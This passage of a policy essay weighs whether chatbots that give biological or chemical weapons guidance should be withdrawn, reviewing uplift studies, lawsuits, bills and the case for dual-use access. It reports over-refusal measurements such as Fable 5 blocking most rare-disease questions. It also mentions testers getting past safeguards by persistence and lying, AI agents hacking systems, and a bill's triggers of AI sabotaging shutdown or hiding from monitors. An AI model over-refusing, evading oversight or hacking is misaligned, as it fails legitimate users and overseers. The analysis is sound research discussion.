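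The experts scored low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true statement and no false one. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78 percent of the time gets the whole question right only about 23 percent of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23). A score of 56 percent corresponds to judging about 91 percent of the statements correctly. On this rough calculation, which assumes that the judgements are independent, the models still judge statements more accurately than the virologists, but the gap is smaller than the headline scores suggest.

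A high score is also weak evidence of what an ordinary user could achieve. The people who wrote the questions knew which details mattered and described them in the right technical terms. A beginner whose cells have died may not know what to mention or which photograph to upload. Hong and colleagues report that 40 percent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image.

### Planning a biological attack on paper

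Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI helps novices write attack plans. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 participants. About 140 worked on biology. These participants had taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but had no degree in it. Each played a lone attacker with a small budget who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Specialists in the science and in terrorism then scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

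The study tested whether a pre-release AI model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them revise an existing one. Some participants wrote a plan with the model, and others used only the internet. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if AI improved the same measure in both comparisons, and each improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Uplift did not meet this standard for biology, chemistry or nuclear smuggling. It did for radiological weapons, and Amazon changed the model until it passed a repeat test.

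This is good evidence that the model did not greatly improve novices' biological plans. But the standard is strict, because a model that was very good at repairing existing plans would not meet it if it were no better than a search engine at starting one. A real attacker might need only the repairs. The specialists' scores were also forecasts, since nobody carried out any of the plans.

The other study, by Reflection, is much smaller. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a virus that once caused a pandemic in a laboratory setting. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight competitor. A specialist marked the plans against 14 criteria. The median score was zero in both groups, and only one person with Beam and two with Kimi K3 scored above zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one participant, who scored 56, accounted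 for about 85 percent of the Kimi K3 group's total.

Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The study compared two AI models but had no internet-only group, so it did not measure uplift directly. The zero scores are still informative, since AI can't have added much to a plan that earned no marks, but they may partly reflect refusals. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65 percent of high-risk biological requests, compared with no more than 36 percent for Kimi K3.

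The score of 56 is the most worrying result, although a single score among ten participants could easily be a fluke. The danger comes from the rare user who does well, and an average can hide that user. If a million people tried something and AI raised the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, a thousand more people would succeed. Samples of 20, or even 153, are too small to detect an effect of that size.

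### Chemical weapons

The most useful evidence on chemical weapons comes from the study by Gupta and colleagues, in which 137 participants planned a chemical attack under the same rules. AI did not materially improve the science in their plans, but it did improve the operational side of plans they had already written, an effect that came close to the threshold.

The specialists judged the model's chemical instruction expert-level in 69 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent for biology. They also thought the AI-assisted chemical plans were more likely to work. Every panel's average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was at least 11 percent for chemical plans, while the lowest panel average for biological plans was 2.6 percent. These figures include whatever the participants would have managed without AI and therefore do not measure uplift. But they fit the view that chemical weapons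 are easier to make than biological ones, so a small amount of help could matter more.

The rest of the evidence is more indirect. Reflection tested the 13 open-weight models on 408 multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. The models scored between 59 and 78 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The questions leave out the most sensitive knowledge, and choosing one of four answers is far easier than solving a problem in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe how a model built for drug discovery produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. But someone with a list of molecules would still have to work out how to make them, and attackers have little need for new poisons because existing ones work.

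None of these studies tested novices in a chemistry laboratory, so the evidence is too weak to say confidently whether AI gives uplift for chemical weapons. The main evidence that it doesn't is one planning study of one unreleased model, and there is even less evidence that it does.

### Is hands-on skill still the barrier?

Much of the disagreement about uplift concerns tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. A biologist may recognise unhealthy cells at a glance without being able to explain how. One side argues that lacking this knowledge remains a barrier even with help from AI. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Chan and colleagues also conclude that practical skill is still a substantial barrier, and the low completion rates in the laboratory trial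 support this conclusion.

Others argue that people overestimate the importance of tacit knowledge, and that a chatbot can replace much of it by explaining what went wrong and what to try next. Chan and colleagues summarise an analysis that takes this view, published after the laboratory trial. It reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live, disease-causing virus from commercially made DNA. This finding is serious, but it concerns the quality of the advice, not whether a beginner could follow it.

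The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the sceptics less clearly than its main result suggests. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task expected to be difficult for novices because it depends on careful technique and a trained eye. This task also showed the clearest sign that AI helped. Assembling DNA went badly partly because the chatbots gave wrong answers about which pieces and materials to use, and better models could correct those errors even if users' manual skills did not improve.

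There is some evidence that models have improved since the trial. Reflection gave its 13 open-weight models ten problems in designing pieces of DNA that would fit together, and 11 of the models solved every problem in at least one of three attempts. The problems differed from the trial's task, and nobody assembled the pieces, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to expect that repeating the trial with current models would produce a larger effect.

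Robots could also do some of the hands-on lab work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini model. They also describe a system in which AI agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people did. A lone attacker is unlikely to own such equipment, but a well-funded group or someone who already works in an automated laboratory might have access to it.

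Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, is the usual historical example of the practical barrier to making a weapon. Its attempts at biological weapons failed even though it had money, members with scientific training and several years to work, far more than a beginner with a chatbot has. If information had been the only obstacle, its scientists should have done better with access to a library.

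But the sect's failures had more than one cause. The anthrax it released was a harmless strain, and a knowledgeable adviser might have pointed this out. It also had trouble with production and release, which depend more on practice. Its chemists did make a working nerve agent without AI. The case shows that biological weapons were hard for one determined group in the 1990s, but not which of its mistakes a modern chatbot would have prevented.

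Aum is also a reminder that the risk extends beyond novices. Chan and colleagues argue that organised groups can turn information into practical ability by pooling skills and equipment, and that experts can use AI to move into neighbouring fields. A group with competent chemists but no virologist might gain more from a chatbot than any of the novices in the trials did, and studies of beginners can't measure that gain.

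### The sceptics' review of 2024

Peppin and colleagues made the most systematic case that concern about AI and biological weapons went further than the evidence supported. They came from universities, a British research institute and two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral AI, which have a commercial interest in the question. Their first main argument about chatbots was that studies comparing AI with the internet had found no statistically significant uplift. Their second was that even if chatbots made information easier to find, nobody had shown that this made a successful attack more likely, because an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

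The first part relied on a handful of early studies. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had asked 45 people to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between teams with and without AI. OpenAI had tested 100 people, half with doctorates in biology, and found at most a mild effect from GPT-4. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but published few details. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged that these studies were small and their methods immature. This also weakens their own conclusion, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. Gupta and colleagues point out that RAND's 45 participants formed only 15 teams.

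Later results from Zhang and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the review's claim that chatbots add little to what people can find on the internet, at least for novices facing difficult biology questions. The review's conclusion about complete attack plans has held up better, because a later and much larger study by Gupta and colleagues also found no material uplift in biology.

The second part of the argument is still strong. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiments testing whether better information led to success at later steps. Hong and colleagues have since run such a trial, and they found the gap between knowing and doing that Peppin and colleagues had predicted. But the results have wide uncertainty and the trial tested older models, so it is much stronger evidence for the sceptics' view of mid-2025 chatbots than for any claim about the products now on sale.

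The review also described specialised biological tools as brittle and of limited danger. These tools have since advanced considerably. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used the Evo models, which are trained on DNA sequences, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. They add that no published study has yet shown a new human pathogen designed entirely by AI and confirmed in the laboratory.

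## What is the argument for withdrawal?

The argument for withdrawal is that an AI system which helps people towards a biological or chemical weapon is an unacceptable product, and that its provider should stop supplying it until it no longer gives that help. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Some AI systems on the market give their users weapons guidance.
2. This guidance makes a biological or chemical attack more likely, or more deadly.
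3. A provider should take such a product off the market unless it can reduce the risk to an acceptable level while the product stays on sale.
4. The providers of these systems cannot do that at present.
5. Therefore, they should withdraw the systems until they can.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are factual. Premise 3 is a moral claim with four separate grounds: product safety, precaution, complicity and incentives.

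### Testing the factual premises

Scientists, reporters and ordinary users have all obtained such guidance from products on sale, so Premise 1 is true of the past. But a provider can withdraw only products it still sells, and the evidence usually concerns older versions. Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that when GAO published its findings on explosives and the power grid, Google responded that the tests had used earlier models.

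Whether premise 1 is true also depends on what counts as giving guidance. According to Mascaro, Anthropic conceded to GAO that testers can extract harmful answers by persisting and lying about why they are asking. Premise 1 is probably true of every capable chatbot if those answers count. If only answers to plain requests count, it is true of fewer chatbots, and a regulator would have to test each one.

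Premise 2 is the least certain. The best laboratory trial was too small to rule out either a large benefit from AI or no benefit, and there is hardly any evidence on chemistry. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models, though he adds that the technology is advancing. However, the premise requires only that an attack becomes more likely, which can be true even if nearly every novice with a chatbot would fail.

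The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI came close to accepting premise 2 in a 2026 letter to Congress. They warned of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. They proposed mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, a duty that would fall mainly on other companies.

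Even if the guidance raises the risk, withdrawing one product might not lower it much, because users can turn to a competitor's, as happened in the chikungunya case. Advocates of withdrawal can reply that any seller of a dangerous product could make this excuse, and that a rule covering all sellers would remove it. Such a rule would work for hosted models, but copies of open-weight models would remain in circulation.

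Premise 4 is false of any provider that can reliably block the guidance and keep the rest of the product running. Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Companies usually repair a product while people keep using it, and ask the public to trust the repair. Under the argument for withdrawal, a provider whose product has failed would have to show that the repair works before resuming sales.

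### Who asks for what

Most of the prominent demands in 2026 were not for withdrawal. Florida came closest to demanding it. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and asked the court to find that the sale and distribution of ChatGPT in the state is a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. A court that agreed could in principle order OpenAI to stop supplying it there. But the suit is mainly about deceptive marketing, children, suicides and mass shootings. In September Uthmeier also asked for a temporary injunction to halt the development of new models until OpenAI had more safety measures in place, according to Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. That would not in itself take the existing ChatGPT off sale.

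Four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco in November. They named biological weapons among the dangers, but ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the order they want as a ban on developing or deploying new models. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants a pause. TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) reports that he warned three chief executives in an August letter that AI-designed viruses could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. A freeze or pause would stop more dangerous products from reaching the market, but the documented answers about weapons came from products that people could already use.

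A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead bar companies from deploying an advanced model until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The tests would cover "weaponization", according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. Of the proposals, this one is closest to premise 3, because a product would have to pass the tests before anyone could buy it.

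The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system, but weapons guidance alone would probably not be grounds for an order. The bill requires an incident such as a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend. Events during structured testing do not count, so GAO's findings would not have been enough. A chatbot that answers a user's question also poorly fits the bill's definition of losing control, which concerns systems that pursue unintended goals. That definition mentions disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context", so a lawyer might still argue that it covers a chatbot that gives weapons guidance against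 its developer's instructions.

Others ask for regulation. Senator Mark Kelly wants safeguards and independent examiners inside AI companies, as Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Senator Maggie Hassan, who commissioned GAO's tests, plans hearings. *ABC-Bench* proposes reserving some abilities for accredited scientists, which would withdraw those abilities from the general market but leave the rest of the product on sale.

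Few of these people ask for withdrawal, apparently in part because weapons guidance was not their main concern. The incidents behind the lawsuits, the shutdown bill and Sanders's letter were mostly cases of AI agents breaking into other people's computer systems. The argument for withdrawal draws on all of these campaigns, but none of them makes quite that argument.

### Product safety

The first ground for premise 3 is that AI companies should follow the same rule as car dealers. In the United States, a dealer may not deliver a new car under a safety recall until it is repaired, regardless of how much the buyer needs it or how unlikely that particular car is to crash. The four nonprofits make this comparison in their complaint, arguing that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. Florida's suit includes two counts of product liability, which The Next Web's *Florida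 becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* calls the most consequential part of the case.

The main objection is that faulty brakes injure people using the car properly, whereas weapons guidance does harm only if somebody decides to commit a crime. Shops sell kitchen knives even though some buyers will stab people with them.

But product law doesn't excuse manufacturers from considering misuse. American rules have required disposable lighters to be child-resistant since 1994, although no manufacturer intends children to play with them. Cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine are a closer comparison, because criminals were using them to make methamphetamine. In 2006 Congress passed a law that moved the medicines behind the counter, limited how much each customer could buy and required proof of identity. The example supports the view that sellers have duties concerning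 criminal misuse, though Congress chose to restrict access to a useful product rather than ban it.

A further difficulty is whether a chatbot's answer is a product at all. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms, and an American appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. But the court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that explains the history of chemical warfare resembles the encyclopedia, while one that diagnoses a failed procedure step by step is more like a chart.

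The product-safety argument for withdrawal is strongest when a provider knows of a specific failure and keeps selling the product without fixing it. It is weaker when the provider fixes each failure quickly, because a safety regulator would normally accept a fix instead of requiring withdrawal.

### Precaution

The second ground is that regulators should act even while the evidence is uncertain. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. By the same principle, an AI regulator should not wait for a larger laboratory trial before acting. If the trial showed a large uplift, the product would have been on sale throughout, and any pandemic it had helped cause could not be undone.

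The possible size of the harm also weakens the usual alternative to precaution, which is to let companies sell their products and make them pay for any damage. A company cannot pay more than it and its insurers can afford. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the filing in the nonprofits' case, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the threat of a lawsuit deters a company less than it should, because other people would bear the worst losses.

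The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every choice carries some risk, including forbidding something, so a principle of avoiding uncertain harm can rule out every option. Withdrawing a chatbot that scientists use might delay a vaccine, which is also an uncertain and possibly irreversible harm.

Sunstein still proposed keeping a narrower form of precaution for potential catastrophes, which helps the advocate of withdrawal. Losing a chatbot for three months would be disruptive, but people could use other tools and the service could return, whereas an engineered epidemic might kill millions before anyone contained it. This argument is persuasive for guidance about pathogens that spread between people, but much less so for most toxins and chemicals, whose harm is more limited. It also supports a short suspension better than a permanent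 ban, because the longer a system is unavailable, the more research is lost.

### Complicity and the weapons treaties

The third reason for withdrawal is that helping someone towards a weapon of mass killing is wrong in itself, however unlikely an attack is. If a customer says he plans to murder someone, a pharmacist who sells him poison cannot excuse the sale by saying that the customer was clumsy and would probably fail. On this view, a company should not weigh such help against the benefits to its other customers.

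The weapons treaties contain a similar rule. In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, acquire or use chemical weapons, or "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention is narrower. It bars member states from transferring biological weapons to anyone, but it bars them from helping only "any State, group of States or international organisations" to make or acquire such weapons. Read literally, the clause on helping does not cover advice to a lone attacker.

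Both articles bind states, so they apply to companies such as OpenAI and Google only through national law. Article VII of the chemical convention requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. Article IV of the biological convention requires members to prohibit and prevent the development, production and acquisition of biological weapons on their territory. The American statutes that carry out these duties make it a crime to assist with such weapons only if the person does so knowingly. A government that leaves a chatbot on the market is not obviously assisting anyone either, although critics could argue that it has done too little to prevent others from assisting.

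The moral version of the argument also faces a difficulty over what the company knows. The pharmacist knew what the customer wanted, but an AI company knows only that some of its many users probably have terrible aims. The publisher of a chemistry textbook knows the same about its readers. If a small chance of helping a murderer were enough to make someone complicit, everyone who teaches chemistry would be complicit.

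Advocates can answer that a company's knowledge changes over time. Once reviewers have shown the company that its product answers a particular request accurately, the next such answer is no longer an accident. This is a good reply, but it gives the company an absolute duty only to stop giving that answer. The company must withdraw the whole product only if it has no other way to stop. For requests that nobody has yet discovered, the company is taking a risk rather than knowingly helping, so the probability of harm still matters.

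### Incentives

The fourth argument is that only the prospect of losing the market will make developers fix the safeguards on future products before release. A company pays for safety tests and loses customers when its model refuses harmless questions, while most of the harm from a weapons attack would fall on people outside the company. A company that delays a release to improve its safeguards may also lose business to a competitor that doesn't. The reported instruction at OpenAI that models should not refuse too often may have been sensible, but it also fits a commercial interest in fewer refusals. Representative Greg Casar complains that the country relies on AI companies to "voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026).

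It is hard to defend the claim that only withdrawal would put financial pressure on AI companies. Under the shutdown bill, a company that disobeyed an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be nearly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest of them. Lawsuits could also add pressure. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* notes that settlements worth hundreds of billions of dollars changed how American companies sold cigarettes, and that a California court has combined 12 product liability cases against OpenAI.

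OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in 2026 without being ordered to withdraw anything. A spokesperson said the pause came after Florida's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). But Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026), reporting the state's request for an injunction, described the pause as already announced, so the request may have had little to do with it.

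The tobacco example shows how slow lawsuits can be. The main American settlement came in 1998, more than thirty years after the Surgeon General publicly linked smoking to lung cancer. A lawsuit for damages also requires a victim and proof of what caused the harm, and after a biological attack it might be impossible to show which AI product, if any, had helped. A regulator can act on a failed test before anyone is hurt. The threat of withdrawal is also credible, since the US government already used an export law in 2026 to keep Anthropic models from the public temporarily because of their hacking abilities.

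However, withdrawing products after a failed test could discourage companies from looking for failures. If a report like Anthropic's account of its five cases could lead to a product's withdrawal, a prudent company would investigate less and publish nothing. Independent testing by examiners such as Kelly's would reduce this problem, because the regulator would no longer depend on the company's own reports. A milder penalty for failures that companies disclose themselves would also help.

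### Does the argument prove too much?

Neither GAO nor Cisco found a chatbot that fully resisted its testers. If one success by a tester makes a product's risk unacceptable, premise 3 requires withdrawing practically every capable chatbot on the market. Critics can treat this as a refutation, because a rule that would remove every product of a useful kind, including the most careful company's, probably sets the wrong standard.

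Withdrawing a system after a single success would be a demanding standard, because the outcome would depend more on how many times testers try than on how good the safeguard is. Suppose a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and after 5,000 attempts the chance is above 99 percent. Real testers do better, because they learn from each refusal.

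The same standard would also apply to far more than AI. Participants in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a university library holds much of what a chatbot learned in training. Advocates of withdrawal can rightly reply that a chatbot gathers scattered facts, adapts them to the user's situation and helps correct mistakes, and that its provider can change its behaviour for everyone at once. These differences justify stricter rules for chatbots than for libraries, but not a requirement that chatbots alone be perfect.

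One way to answer the objection is to accept that all capable chatbots should be withdrawn. If every car on the market had a fuel tank that exploded in minor collisions, no manufacturer could defend itself by pointing out that the others had the same fault. Governments have removed whole classes of useful products before, including leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The nonprofits and Sanders make a similar argument about new models, because they regard the failures as evidence that the whole industry is moving too fast. But governments phased out leaded petrol and the ozone-damaging chemicals over years, while manufacturers developed substitutes, and they had much firmer evidence of harm than anyone has for weapons guidance. A sudden withdrawal of all capable chatbots would leave no time to develop substitutes.

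It would also defeat the argument from incentives. The threat of losing the market makes a company work harder on safeguards only if that work could save its product. If every product fails whatever its developer does, a company will lose the market even if it spends heavily on safeguards.

The other answer is to define "acceptable level" as something short of perfection. Car regulators accept that cars will sometimes crash, but they look for particular defects, such as a fuel tank that ruptures in a low-speed crash, and ask how serious the defect is and whether the manufacturer can correct it. For weapons guidance, the comparable facts would be how much skill and effort it takes to get an answer, whether specialists judge it accurate and useful, how much harm the resulting weapon could do, and how fast the provider stops the failure from recurring.

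The standard for an "acceptable" chatbot has to include a minimum that does not depend on what competitors do, even if regulators raise that minimum as safeguards improve. If a chatbot only had to be no worse than competing products, a dangerous one could stay on the market as long as the others were at least as dangerous.

These changes narrow premise 3 to the claim that a provider should take a product off the market if people with little skill can get accurate and seriously harmful weapons guidance from it and the provider cannot promptly stop this in any other way. The 8,000-word answer that Google's Deep Research gave to a plain question about a pandemic virus could have met the first condition if specialists had confirmed that it was accurate enough to be useful. It would not have met the second if Google could have blocked the answer within days. The chikungunya case would not meet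 the first condition, because the users were experts and Anthropic's classifier blocked their most direct request. GAO's tests are harder to classify. The investigators had to get past safeguards, but they did so quickly with common techniques, so similar results for biological weapons would be a serious reason to consider withdrawal.

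## What is the argument for keeping dual-use information available?

The argument for access is that most knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons is also ordinary knowledge in medicine, farming and public health, and that far more people need it for those purposes than would use it in an attack. Much of it is already in libraries and on the internet. Restricting it therefore harms honest users, who accept a refusal, more than determined attackers, who look elsewhere. Withdrawing a general-purpose system does even more harm, because people who use it to write software or translate letters lose it too.

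### What the knowledge is for

German chemists discovered sarin in the 1930s while looking for insecticides, and many insecticides still act on the same enzyme as nerve agents. A doctor treating a farm worker for pesticide poisoning therefore needs much of the same toxicology as a doctor treating the victims of a chemical attack. Pest control companies need to know how their poisons affect people as well as rats. Laboratories that design tests for dangerous pathogens need to know how those pathogens vary, and officials preparing for an attack need to know what an attacker could do.

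Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two more examples of medical work that required dangerous knowledge. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

AI companies also say their models speed up such work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 in June 2026, it credited them with proposing new hypotheses in the life sciences and speeding up the development of treatments. These claims come from the company selling the models, and it is hard to say how many patients have benefited so far.

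According to SFist (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also argued that the information in the conversations scientists shared with the New York Times was already public. Pearl makes a similar argument about a different kind of violence. Members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl thinks a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them just as much.

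### What over-blocking has cost

Fable 5 provides the clearest measurements of what happens when a company blocks too much. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson et al., 2026) compared it with two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 on standard medical test questions. The table shows the share of questions the models refused in the four text-only tests.

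| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Highest refusal rate among the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam questions | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Specialist exam questions | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms | 99.4% | 0.0% |

The refused questions were not especially hard. Fable 5 did not correctly answer 258 licensing exam questions, mostly because it refused, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. Many of the rare-disease cases concerned inherited childhood disorders such as phenylketonuria, which have no obvious connection with weapons. Rewording the request more neutrally recovered only about 9 percent of the refused cases.

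These figures probably overstate what an ordinary user lost. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass blocked requests to a less capable model, but Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the programming interface, found no sign of this in any of the 1,945 refusals. Someone using the chat application might have received a weaker answer instead of none. The tests also predate an August 2026 update that, according to Anthropic, cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85 percent. But requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. So the update helped patients and students more than the scientists whose work is central to the argument for access.

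*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 research requests for help with protein design, arranged in groups of three. The requests in each group described nearly the same task, but one concerned a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism or a toxin. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent, so a scientist's access to help depended heavily on which company's model they used.

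Refusals do more damage when a model runs a long process by itself, because one refusal can stop the whole process. If a project has ten steps and the model has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing each one, the project finishes only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Filters over-block partly because attackers are rare. Suppose 1 in every 100,000 biology questions is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 percent of the harmful questions and only 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million questions, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Even a very accurate filter would block roughly a thousand harmless questions for each harmful one.

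Companies can still reduce how often their models refuse legitimate requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) suggests that current safeguards react to the wording of a request more than to the biology, so a harmless task can fail because it contains a suspicious word. *BioTIER* (2026) mentions a study of 32 models in which those that blocked more harmful requests also rejected more harmless ones, and another in which extra training reduced wrongful refusals without making the model less safe. In the tests by Weidener and colleagues, the model that best distinguished harmless requests from the most sensitive ones, Grok 4.20, ranked only seventh for refusals overall, yet it refused every request in a separate, openly harmful set. Weidener and colleagues all work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their test covers only protein design. Even so, their results are good evidence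 that a model can refuse clearly harmful requests without refusing most legitimate ones.

### Was the CDC blocked?

In July 2026, Constantin reported that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Evidence that restrictions meant to prevent epidemics had slowed the response to an outbreak would strongly support the argument for access. But Constantin gives no names or dates, and does not say what the researchers asked or how long the block lasted. Pearl and The Decoder covered the same Wall Street Journal investigation but do not mention any such block.

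The outbreak was probably the one on the cruise ship MV Hondius in May 2026. In an Associated Press article, Stobbe (2026) criticised the CDC for failing to send investigators quickly or alert doctors in time, so any delay may have had other causes. It is also unclear how CDC staff were using Claude. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reports that the CDC's parent department disabled its employees' access after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

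The CDC researchers may well have run into a filter. A forum user, pell, reported in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that when they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine, the chat paused and a message offered an older model instead. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but it fits what researchers have measured on other models. There is no good evidence, however, that a filter harmed the response to the outbreak.

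### From blocked answers to a missing product

Filters cause all these losses, and withdrawal would cause greater ones. Anthropic defends Fable 5's broad filter by saying that it would otherwise have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Users did lose the whole model in June 2026, when Anthropic took it down after the US export order about hacking. Okonkwo and colleagues note that public access through the programming interface returned on July 1. Until then, programmers and translators went without the model along with everyone else, although the order had nothing to do with most of their work.

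Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, argues that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to prove that it is unusually harmful. The biologist says that all technology is dual-use and that products built for ordinary customers are seldom dangerous enough to justify restrictions in advance. People also remember the regulations that lasted, such as those for aircraft, and forget the ones that failed. For example, the United States once controlled exports of encryption software as it did weapons. It relaxed the rules around 2000, and encryption now protects online banking.

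The encryption example shows that governments can overestimate a danger and underestimate a benefit. But a mistake about encryption would not have started a pandemic, so the case for precaution was weaker there. The biologist also concedes that a sudden jump from failing at school chemistry to organising the production of sarin would be concerning. The post's answer is that abilities grow gradually, which gives society time to respond. That is reassuring only if somebody measures the abilities as they grow and acts on the results. The post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells training material to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the debate.

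### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the opposing concern in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. False instructions for a weapon do not count, although they may be dangerous to the person who tries them.

Bostrom distinguished several types of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which of many known facts matters. Attention hazards weaken the claim that public information can do no further harm, because an attacker may not know which of a million published papers to read.

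Bostrom classified information hazards but did not propose a policy for them. Deciding whether to suppress hazardous information still requires comparing its risk with its value, and three earlier disputes show how people have done so.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

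In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article as a precaution. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would damage free speech, while a mistaken publication could contribute to a nuclear war.

The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November, and no appeals court ruled on whether the ban was lawful.

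Supporters of access can point out that the ban failed as soon as one other person worked out the same facts, and that there is no public evidence that the article helped anyone build a bomb. But nuclear materials are scarce, so publishing the design was less dangerous than publishing equally good instructions for a weapon made from common materials.

### The bird flu papers

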